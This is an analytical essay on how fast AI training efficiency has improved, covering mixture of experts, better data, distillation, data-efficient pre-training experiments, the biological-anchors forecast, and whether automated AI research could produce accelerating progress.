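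The extrapolated totals are therefore weak evidence about the exact size of the gain. The evidence that the slopes differ is better, because the gap between LSTMs and Transformers widened within the range that Gundlach's team measured. The small changes also stayed small throughout that range.

### Mixture of experts

One large change, the mixture-of-experts design, may be missing from this account. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. The model can hold more knowledge without doing more arithmetic per token. Gundlach's team didn't test this design because it is hard to get working in very small models, and instead used a fixed gain of about 2× from earlier studies.

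Later work suggests a larger gain that grows with compute. Forethought cites one scaling-law study that found a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Both studies found that the gain grows with scale, but their figures are hard to reconcile because the larger gain comes from less compute. The revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also acknowledges that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may depend on compute, though they fall outside the period it covers.

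A reader made a related criticism in a comment on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong about their paper. A mixture-of-experts model needs more training text per active parameter than an ordinary model, so a study that gives both the same amount underestimates the mixture's gain. Using a January 2025 paper that tuned the amount of data separately, the reader estimated the gain at about 3× when one expert in eight is active and 6× when one in thirty-two is. If these larger estimates are right, important inventions continued after the Transformer. The estimates would also add to the evidence that the largest gains grow with compute.

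### Better data

Gundlach's team trained every model on the same collection of web text, so their experiments couldn't detect gains from better text. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is improvement in the training data. Ho finds this plausible, partly because companies spend so heavily on that data. Developers once trained on largely unsorted web pages. They now filter these pages, choose the mixture of subjects, pay experts to write new material, and use AI models to write more. Surge AI, which supplies such material, had revenue of over a billion dollars.

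*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Dwarkesh Patel published on his website in September 2026, describes an experiment that separates gains from model recipes from gains from training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different collections of text aren't comparable.

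The oldest collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to select pages that would improve a model's performance. Switching from the oldest text to the newest reduced the compute needed for a given score by 12×, or 1.51× a year. Switching from the oldest model recipe to the newest reduced it by only 3.7×, or 1.24× a year.

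Multiplying the two gains would give 44×, but models with both the newest text and the newest recipe improved by only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. The researchers call the two kinds of gain mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add in test scores don't necessarily multiply as compute savings, and here the combined saving is well below the product, as it was with Gundlach's bundle of small changes.

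The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on the Reddit-linked pages. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so much of the Pile's variety may not have improved the scores.

Better filtering may help large models less. A small model has little capacity, so it does better with carefully chosen data, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that with enough compute the best policy is not to filter at all. In larger runs, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, Li and colleagues (2024), whose study Gundlach's team reviews, claimed a 10× gain for their own dataset, but most common web collections were within 3× of one another.

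The experiment probably also undervalues the changes to models. Many of them stop a large training run from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A compute-equivalent gain can't fully measure this benefit, because it compares how much compute two working methods need, and an old recipe may fail at the size of a modern run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that making more compute usable was the main contribution of model research, more important than saving FLOP.

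Still, Ho wrote in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Existing scale-dependent inventions can't explain that improvement, because they become more valuable only when training runs grow. Better data and the new kinds of training that produce reasoning models seem more likely explanations.

### Distillation

Some of the best training material comes from larger models, through distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Counting the compute for the small model alone would give a gain of more than 30×.

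Training DistilBERT required training BERT first, and the two together took about 103% of the compute used for BERT alone. Distillation therefore can't produce new abilities by itself, because the small model learns to copy answers that a larger model could already give.

Distillation can still help indirectly at the frontier. A company might train a very large model, keep it private, and sell a smaller one that learned from it. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI made o3 partly this way, from GPT-4.5. The smaller model might then be the best one available to the public, but counting only its own training compute would leave out much of the compute used to create it.

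AI-written data can also train a model to outperform the system that wrote it, if something other than that system supplies new information. One of Byrnes's readers gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which generated its training games by playing against itself. The rules determined who won each game, so the program could learn from moves better than those it already knew. In ordinary distillation, the student learns only from the teacher's answers.

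The same reader doubted that distillation could explain years of steady progress. They argued that once every small model is distilled, the method gives no further advantage unless someone improves it. Byrnes replied that the teachers keep getting better. Someone might distil an older flagship model into a student with 100 billion parameters and, a year later, get the same scores by distilling a newer flagship into one with 40 billion. The second student costs less to run, even though the distillation method hasn't changed. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason running costs at a fixed level of quality fall by about 3× a year. If so, the decline depends on someone continuing to pay for better large models.

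### How much the small inventions add up to

In February 2026, Byrnes estimated the gains since 2018 from improvements to the core learning algorithm, which includes the network's design, the optimiser and similar choices. He excluded the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He allowed 2× or 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for the small changes that Gundlach's team tested, and another 2× for inventions they didn't test. He put the total at probably below 10×, or about 30% a year. Byrnes says he has no experience of training LLMs and wrote the post quickly. His first version gave 3× to 5×, and he raised the estimate after readers pointed out things he had missed.

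Byrnes's estimate leaves out several kinds of progress that he considers important. He doesn't quantify methods that let a model handle much longer texts without running out of memory. He puts better data, human feedback, reasoning training and code optimized for particular chips in a separate category. A developer may therefore have seen far more than 10× of software progress since 2018 without contradicting his estimate.

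Byrnes checked his estimate against nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train. Karpathy puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000, so the cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could break down as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600.

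Only the hardware factor follows a published trend, a 30% yearly rise in computation per dollar. Byrnes chose the other factors to see whether his account could fit, and another set could fit just as well. Still, the breakdown shows how progress can be fast overall even if the estimate for learning algorithms is low. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100×, or about 1.9× a year. This is catch-up progress, so its rate may differ from the rate at the frontier.

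One reader objected that Gundlach's team had tested only six of the field's more than forty inventions. (The reader disclosed that Claude had written most of the comment.) The reader's list included several changes in DeepSeek's models and a newer optimiser, Muon, which the reader considered worth about 2× by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper deliberately stops in mid-2023 because it was trying to explain an estimate for that period. The team knows about the later inventions and thinks they matter.

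The reader also pointed to Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind. On a test of everyday reasoning, it matched two open model families from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though it followed Kaplan's mistaken advice on model size. The reader took this as evidence of large unpublished algorithmic gains. Byrnes thought the training data could explain it, since Gopher's included about twenty times as much text from books. Nobody in the exchange could separate the two explanations, and comparisons of finished models from different companies usually have the same problem.

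### Amodei's compute multipliers

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes much faster progress. In a 2025 essay he wrote that leading companies regularly discover "compute multipliers", changes that give the same result for less money. Many are worth about 1.2×, some about 2×, and an occasional one about 10×. His guess of about 4× a year would compound to 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes doesn't hold Amodei to that number but reads the essay as implying at least 3,000× over those years. Byrnes's own estimate for learning algorithms is less than 10×, which leaves a factor of several hundred to explain.

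Byrnes suspects that some of the measured gains come from counting the same improvement twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It then buys more chips, which spend more time waiting for data from one another, and the figure falls to 40%. When its engineers raise it back to 60%, training becomes 1.5 times faster, and they might call this a compute multiplier. But someone who estimates the company's compute from its larger stock of chips, assuming the usual 60%, has already counted that gain. Something similar can happen when a new chip processes less precise numbers faster and engineers adapt the training software to use them, because the hardware and software teams can both claim the speedup.

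This kind of work is also limited, since no company can use more than 100% of a chip's speed. Published figures for large training runs range from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024, so Byrnes thinks it can't account for a factor of hundreds.

Several readers thought Byrnes had misread Amodei. Amodei gave 4× as the rate "today" and a lower one for 2020, so applying 4× to the past seven years may overstate his claim. Byrnes finds a large acceleration unlikely because the easiest improvements should have come first, though one reader pointed out that many more people now work on the problem. Another reader had assumed that compute multipliers included better data. If they do, much of the disagreement would disappear, but Byrnes thinks Amodei's wording points to architecture and hardware instead. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing which multipliers Anthropic counted.

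A recent acceleration would fit what Millidge saw in 2025. He described 2022 to 2024 as a period when developers had mostly scaled up what they already had. Now he saw that leading laboratories had begun to adopt larger changes to the architecture, including DeepSeek's way of reducing the memory needed for long texts, and that the Muon optimizer was starting to replace AdamW. He still thought that data had driven most of the progress.

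## Whether models are also learning from less data

A model can need less training compute without needing less text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens of text. Reaching a given performance often takes less compute with fewer parameters and more tokens. The Chinchilla correction worked this way. According to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat much larger models that used the same compute on fewer tokens. With the same 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a model four times its size could have been trained on only 350 billion tokens. Developers who adopted the new rule used compute more efficiently but needed more text.

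The cost of running models also encourages developers to train on more data. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller one for longer, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from 2025, was trained on about 21,000.

### A person's words and a model's tokens

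The number of words people hear and read by adulthood varies widely, so a range is more useful than a single figure. The low end is 100 million words, the upper limit for the larger text collection in the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on small collections of text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes this amount as developmentally realistic. The high end is about 800 million words, which is how much the tireless reader who gets through 3 billion words in seventy years would have read by age eighteen.

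Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to a description repeated in Kaitchup's *SlimQwen Compression, Elastic Models, and Aurora Optimization*. At about three-quarters of an English word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the BabyLM limit and 34,000 times the tireless reader's total. The 12-billion-parameter base model behind *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which is about 150,000 times the BabyLM limit and 19,000 times the reader's total.

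Comparing how much text models and people learn from exaggerates how much worse a model is at learning any one thing, because a person doesn't try to learn dozens of languages and most of an encyclopaedia. A fairer test is to give a model about as much text as a person gets and measure how much it can improve with better training.

### Using more compute on the same text

Developers have their own reasons to want models that learn from less data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows 3% a year while pre-training compute grows fourfold. If both trends continue, companies will have far more compute than new text to use it on. The simplest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. According to a 2023 result cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, but the benefit falls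 quickly after that.

Kim's team limited themselves to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute. They began with the usual method for scarce data, training a larger model on repeated passes over the same text. Beyond a certain point, this made the model worse at predicting new text because it fitted the peculiarities of its training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

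Larger models did better again once the team used stronger regularisation, which pushes models towards simpler solutions. The team used weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, and found that the largest models needed about thirty times the usual amount. The team then trained groups of models from different random starting points and averaged the predictions within each group. One such ensemble, made of three 300-million-parameter models, did better than the team's estimate for a single regularised model of unlimited size.

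To express such an improvement as a saving in data, researchers choose a reference recipe and work out how much text it would need to reach the same loss, a procedure that *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) sets out. The reference here is the usual recipe at its best. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives its predicted loss with D billion tokens as

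loss = 1.30 / D^0.23 + 1.89.

With 0.2 billion tokens, the loss is about 3.77. Kim's team estimated that ensembles of regularised models could lower it to 3.17, and the reference recipe would need a little over a billion tokens to match that. The data multiplier is therefore about 5; the team calculated 5.17×.

The 5.17× figure is the limit of fitted curves as both the number of models and their size go to infinity, and nobody has trained a model that achieves it. The best ensemble the team trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and achieved 3.75×, while the best single model achieved 2.09×.

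Training the ensemble took a lot of compute, about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP if each of the five models made sixteen passes, as the team's tuning rule implies. A Chinchilla-style single pass over the same text would take about 10^16 FLOP, although it would produce a worse model than the reference recipe. Running five models also takes more compute than running one, but distillation removes most of the extra compute. The team used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate new text, then trained one model of that size on the new and original text together. That model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of its size.

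### BabyLM and Slowrun

The BabyLM competition has run every year since 2023, so it should be a good place to look for steady progress. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that entrants train on up to 10 million or 100 million words and may make ten passes over them, with no limit on FLOP. The 2025 winner of the smaller track for language tasks learned by filling in hidden words, using a method that adjusted which words to hide during training.

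It is unclear how much the 2025 BabyLM entries improved on earlier ones, because two versions of the abstract of *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) differ. One reports that entries in two tracks beat the best methods of previous years. The other reports only that entries beat the baselines, and in a different pair of tracks. Both report that more training compute didn't always bring better results, which is some evidence that the better methods' gains don't come only from using more compute.

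*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) follows the new guidelines and lets the model learn how to split words into pieces during training. With 100 million words and ten passes, its better model averaged 53.7% over six sets of tests, compared with 50.6% for the organisers' GPT-2 baseline and 42.9% for guessing. But when the researchers added the method to GPT-2, the average rose by only 0.2 points. Nobody has shown how much more text the baseline would need to catch up, so we can't calculate a data multiplier from these scores. We also can't tell from them whether the gain would persist with more than 100 million words.

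NanoGPT Slowrun, a project of the research group Q Labs, limits training data to 100 million tokens of web text but allows unlimited compute. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a 10× saving in data in March, within weeks of the project's start. An ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in all, performed as well as an ordinary model would with a billion tokens.

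By June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) had raised the data saving to 12.9× in *q0*. Their method gets many models out of a few training runs. After every two passes, they save a copy of the model, then increase the size of the training adjustments again so that the next copy settles on a somewhat different solution. After a warm-up, each copy also learns from the predictions of the one before it. Finally, they use text that none of the copies was trained on to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions. Two runs totalling 256 passes gave a saving of about 12×. Five runs totalling 960 passes gave 12.9×, so nearly four times the compute increased the saving only slightly.

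These multipliers aren't comparable with Kim's. Slowrun measures its savings against nanochat, the small open project that Byrnes used in his cost breakdown, while Kim's team measured theirs against a recipe already tuned for scarce data. The saving also depends on the test used. When Mandal's team calculated it from exam scores instead of loss, it ranged from 13× to 20× across three tests.

Slowrun's 100 million tokens are about 75 million words, which is no more than a person takes in growing up. Its largest experiment took at least 10^21 FLOP, about a thousandth of the working figure for a human upbringing. The resulting model was still weak, scoring 49% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing gets about 25%. A developer could use a thousand times more compute on the same text before exceeding the human figure, but the small gain from 256 to 960 passes suggests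 that this method would benefit little from it.

### Larger models and more text

Kim's team repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the estimated saving stayed at about 5×. As the amount of text increases, the fitted curves for the old and new recipes also fall at nearly the same rate, which would make the saving constant at any scale. The team calls this analysis preliminary. It covers only four amounts of text, and every estimate for the ensembles already relies on two earlier extrapolations. Mandal's team reports results only for 100 million tokens.

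A less encouraging result comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, then measured how much a repeated token was worth compared with a new one. They put the answer into the scaling law by replacing the amount of text D with

D + η × D′,

where D′ is the number of extra tokens and η lies between 0 (worthless) and 1 (as good as new). As the passes mount up, η falls, so the extra tokens can never be worth more than a fixed multiple of the original text. Qin's team calls this ceiling R* and fits it with

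R* = K × (D/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41),

where the natural logarithm of K is 10.93. Both exponents are negative, so the ceiling falls as models get larger and as they have more text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives a ceiling of about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters and about 4 for one with 600 million. For 7 billion parameters it gives about 1.5, which means that endless repetition would be worth one and a half extra copies of the text. That last figure extrapolates to a model more than ten times larger than any they trained.

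This doesn't refute the claim of a constant 5×, because Qin's team didn't test ensembles. Kim's and Slowrun's largest models also had far more parameters than tokens, and under the formula, repetition can help more in that case. But keeping those proportions at a larger scale takes a lot of computation. Slowrun uses 18 parameters for every token. With a trillion tokens, each model would need 18 trillion parameters, and one pass would take about 10^26 FLOP, five times the estimate for all of GPT-4's training. The 256 passes of the smaller *q0* experiment would take nearly 3 × 10^28. A developer who used this method to narrow the data gap with the brain would greatly widen the gap in computation.

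Even if a 12.9× saving carried over fully to a model like Qwen3-1.7B, the model would still use roughly 2,600 to 21,000 times as much data as a person.

### No yearly trend to extrapolate

The published multipliers rose from 5× in September 2025 to 10× in March 2026 and 12.9× in June, but they are very weak evidence of a trend. The first is a theoretical limit relative to one reference recipe, the other two are results relative to another, and part of the last increase came from running the same method for longer. The techniques, ensembles and regularisation, aren't new either. They were standard when language researchers worked with small collections of text, and they mattered less while the supply of web text seemed unlimited. Going back to them may produce a quick, one-time gain, which wouldn't show how much progress to expect in a second year.

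Older records don't establish a trend in how much data models need. A statistical model fitted by Ho and colleagues in 2024 attributed most of the gains to data and fewer to model size. But Epoch AI calls this weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result. The statistical model also can't distinguish cleaner text from a better learner, since both increase how much is learned from a given number of tokens.

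How much less data a new model appears to need depends heavily on the model it is compared with. For example, Kaitchup reports that the AI company Tilde trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens with its new optimiser, Aurora. The model matched or approached Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained on 360 times as much text, on two tests of everyday reasoning and language. But Alibaba had trained Qwen3-1.7B far beyond the point where more text helps most, so much of the difference may come from how little that model gained from its last trillions of tokens. Training two models on the same text, one with Aurora and one with an older optimiser, would be a better test of Aurora.

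A usable trend would require testing methods from several years on the same text, with the same reference recipe and a stated compute limit. BabyLM comes closest, but its reported scores show no clear, steady improvement from year to year. For now, there is no sound basis for projecting how fast the data gap will close.

### Synthetic data and practice

Developers who are short of human writing can also generate text. Qin's team had a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrite each document as questions, tables and other formats, up to sixteen times. When small models had little text to train on, this helped more than repetition did. But at 20 tokens per parameter, repetition was clearly better once models had about 190 million parameters, and the fitted curves suggest that rewriting does almost nothing for models above 7 billion. Other kinds of synthetic text may work better. *Data-efficient pre-training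 by scaling synthetic megadocs* found that long artificial documents gave a lower loss than simple rewrites on long pieces of code and Wikipedia articles, and that their gains showed less sign of levelling off.

Some of the most impressive savings depend on a teacher model that has already been trained on large amounts of text. *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens* describes small models that copy the internal workings of stronger ones. After training on only 20 billion tokens, the small models match others trained on trillions. The 20 billion doesn't include the data used to train the teachers, which were versions of Llama and Qwen. The same objection applies to Qin's rewriting model, which learned to write from other people's text before it did any rewriting.

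It doesn't apply to self-distillation. Kim's team trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million tokens, had it generate text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on both. The student did better than its teacher, and about as well as the estimated limit for a single regularised model of any size. The process used no outside text, so this is a real improvement in data efficiency, though it took more compute. One theory is that self-distillation works like a small ensemble, because the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns itself.

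Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human text in a different way. A model attempts a task, a program grades the result, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The grades give the model information that nobody had to write out as examples. People still have to build the tasks and graders, which Epoch AI includes in the billions that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data. The model also learns from its own attempts, which aren't included in a count of human-written tokens. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself, far more than any person could play in a lifetime.

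So developers may be able to keep improving their models after human text runs short, while the models remain slow learners by human standards. Researchers don't yet know how a system could learn an unfamiliar skill from a handful of examples, as a person can learn a card game in an evening. If no system has a skill yet, there is no stronger model to learn it from, and for many skills no program can grade the attempts. A trained model can often follow a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, but it draws on trillions of tokens of earlier training to do so, and its parameters don't change.

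Kim's team tested how efficiently a trained model learns more about one subject. They took Llama 3.2 3B, which averaged 24% on three mathematics tests, and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models reached 40.6% with 4 billion tokens, slightly better than a single model given 73 billion tokens under the original settings. The team counts this as a 17.5× gain in data efficiency. But 4 billion tokens is about 3 billion words, about as many as a tireless reader could read in a lifetime.

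## How long the gradual route would take

If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, the time it takes to close a gap is

years = log(gap) / log(yearly gain).

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The working figure for a human upbringing is 10^24 FLOP, so the gap is a factor of 500. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, closing the gap would take log(500) / log(3) = 2.70 / 0.477, or about 5.7 years.

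| Yearly gain | Where the rate comes from | Years for a 5-fold gap | Years for a 500-fold gap | Years for a 50,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Byrnes, for core learning algorithms since 2018 | 6.1 | 24 | 41 |
| 2.23× | Gundlach's team, for 2012 to 2023 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 13.5 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 1.5 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

The smallest gap comes from the top of Carlsmith's plausible range for an upbringing, 10^26 FLOP, and the largest from the bottom, 10^22 FLOP. Because the time depends on the logarithm of the gap, even a hundredfold error in the gap changes the answer by only about four years at 3× a year. Errors in the rate can change it more. The 500-fold gap takes under three years to close at 10× a year and 24 years at 1.3×. If Whitfill's correction is right and the rate is only 12% a year, it takes 55 years.

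The formula gives how long the training compute needed for one fixed capability would take to fall to the human figure of 10^24 FLOP. It doesn't describe the largest models, whose training compute has been growing about fourfold a year and so gets further from that figure even as the methods improve.

### What the sum assumes

The calculation treats Grok 4 as already having a person's general ability. If human-level ability would instead take a hundred times Grok 4's compute with the same methods, the gap would be 50,000×, and closing it at 3× a year would take almost ten years.

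Buying more chips would produce the first human-level system sooner but wouldn't shorten those ten years. If compute grows fourfold a year while efficiency triples, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and developers gain the missing factor of 100 in less than two years. But training that system would take about 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and developers would need another eight years of software progress to reduce that to 10^24 FLOP.

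Another assumption is that a rate measured in one setting applies in another. At Scher's catch-up rate of 60× a year, the 500-fold gap would close in 18 months, but that rate applies only once some system already has human-level ability. Grok 4 is also an awkward starting point. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction in a month is equivalent to more than 200-million-fold a year (5^12), a rate that Ho doubts reflects genuine software progress. Starting from GPT-5 would reduce the gap to 100-fold and the wait at 3× a year to 4.2 years.

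The calculation also assumes that the compute needed keeps falling until it reaches the brain's level. Some kinds of progress, such as making fuller use of each chip, have an obvious limit. If 10^24 FLOP is roughly right for the brain, then some learner can reach human ability with that much compute, but a Transformer might not be able to.

### The biological-anchors forecast

One of the best-known AI forecasts went wrong mainly because it used too low a rate of algorithmic progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would have enough effective compute to train an AGI. She drew several guesses at the amount needed from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, and weighted them. Then she projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency forward to find when developers would meet the requirement. Her forecast centred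 on the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's forecast with what happened over the next five years. She was close on spending and on the price of computation. But she assumed algorithmic progress of about 1.3× a year, which Epoch AI later put at 3×, and she left out the growing length of training runs. Altogether, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, and it grew 10.7×. Her forecast required effective compute to grow by something like twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one.

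Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's rate for image classifiers, about 1.7× a year, but assumed slower progress. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure how much compute an AGI would need, so improvements would have to come indirectly. She also thought an AGI might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision and movement. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

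Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019, and that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered. Erdil and Besiroglu's ImageNet results fit this explanation, but their fastest rates are too uncertain to show how large the effect is.

Readers of the article disagreed about whether the low rate was an honest mistake. One suggested that social pressure had shaped the result, and that if the rate had been higher, another input would have been changed to keep the date respectable. The author replied that only one usable study had existed, and that even rounding its figure in the other direction would have put AGI far too late. But the first reader noted that Cotra later shortened her forecast by making about five changes, none of which simply raised this rate, so the model could evidently produce other dates.

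Cotra's estimate of the gap also had a weakness. She judged machines to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays a reader's observation that she based this largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, regardless of the state of machine learning. But if efficiency improves 3.6× a year, an error of a whole order of magnitude moves the date by less than two years.

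Davidson's 2023 update of the model allowed for AI speeding up research and gave a median date of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it two years later, the date moved to 2030. That date could still be wrong, because the model may have other errors. The dates in the table above also depend on growth rates.

### If training compute grows more slowly

All these rates come from years in which training runs grew enormously. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give several reasons why that growth may slow, including shortages of electricity and capital. Local opposition is another reason, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

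If the most important gains depend on scale, as Gundlach's experiments suggest, they will slow down as well. At the rates Forethought derives from those experiments, the 500-fold gap would take about five years to close if training runs kept growing as they did, and nearly ten if compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Counting the same gains from 2012 instead of 2017 raises these estimates to 8 and 16 years. Without another invention as large as the Transformer, progress at a fixed scale would be much slower still.

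Greenblatt reached a similar view by judgement. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded when Grok 3 was new, he estimated that effective compute was growing about 13× a year and guessed that this would fall to 2× or 3× if the world's AI compute stopped growing. At 2× a year, closing the 500-fold gap would take about nine years.

Scale-dependence is also a problem particularly for reaching brain-level efficiency, because developers have to get the same ability from a smaller training run, and scale-dependent improvements help small runs least. A method that greatly improves results at 5 × 10^26 FLOP might do much less at 10^24.

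Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in an appendix:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A reaches T, further research achieves nothing until someone adds compute. They don't claim that AI works this way, and they suggest a less discouraging reading of the history. Developers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because huge training runs were what they were planning. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that do better at a fixed size.

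Forethought argues that scale-dependence could even raise expectations of future gains, because each increase in compute makes a new set of improvements worth having. A method that gives 3× now might give 100× in a much larger run, where researchers would be unlikely to miss it. For example, if nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, a badly built one might beat an LSTM by only 100× instead of 1,000×, and researchers would still notice. So if developers scaled up to 10^32 FLOP and then stopped, they might find many improvements that don't work at today's 10^27. Past progress at a fixed scale would then be a poor guide to future progress.

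This argument is hard to weigh because nobody can estimate how many improvements could be found at a scale nobody has tried. It is a better reason to widen the range of forecasts than to raise the central one. The improvements would also require a vast increase in compute first, so they would benefit very expensive systems before cheap ones.

### If AI does the research

The rate of progress could also rise. Most people who expect a sharp acceleration expect it to come from AI systems taking over AI research. The size of the acceleration depends on the returns to research, usually written r. Each time cumulative research effort on AI software doubles, efficiency is multiplied by 2^r, so it doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

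To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose that AI systems do all the research and that a gain in efficiency produces an equal gain in research, because the same chips can run more copies. Each doubling of cumulative research effort takes twice as much work as the one before. With r = 1, each doubling also makes the systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes the same time and efficiency grows at a steady rate. With r = 2, they work four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The result is a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. With r = 0.5, they work only 1.4 times as fast, so each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last and the acceleration fades.

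Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple one, which holds when efficiency has been growing at a steady rate:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

The calculation uses efficiency growth of 3× a year, from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The leading companies' staff and their compute for experiments have each also grown about 3× a year. This gives r = ln(3) / ln(3) = 1, the threshold value.

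This result depends heavily on the disputed rate of progress. With Epoch AI's 10× a year, the same formula gives ln(10) / ln(3), or 2.1. With 1.5× a year, which Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach's results for small training runs, it gives 0.37. People who disagree about how fast efficiency has been improving will therefore disagree about whether progress from automated research would keep speeding up or die out.

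Ho thinks earlier estimates of r need two corrections, one upward and one downward. They assumed progress of 3× a year, which he now considers too low. They also credited research effort with gains that came from applying a few old inventions to larger training runs, and extra researchers can't reproduce those gains if the training runs stay the same size. After weighing both corrections, he finds a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, though he doesn't rule it out.

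### The 15% threshold

More efficient training doesn't automatically produce more research, so Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback loop into three parts. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips, and find that it could if

returns to research × extra research per gain in capability × gain in capability per gain in efficiency > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the *Rosetta Stone* paper's scale. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. If the returns to research are 1, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research more than about 15% (1/6.5) more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to increase research productivity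 by that much.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same period to reach the threshold.

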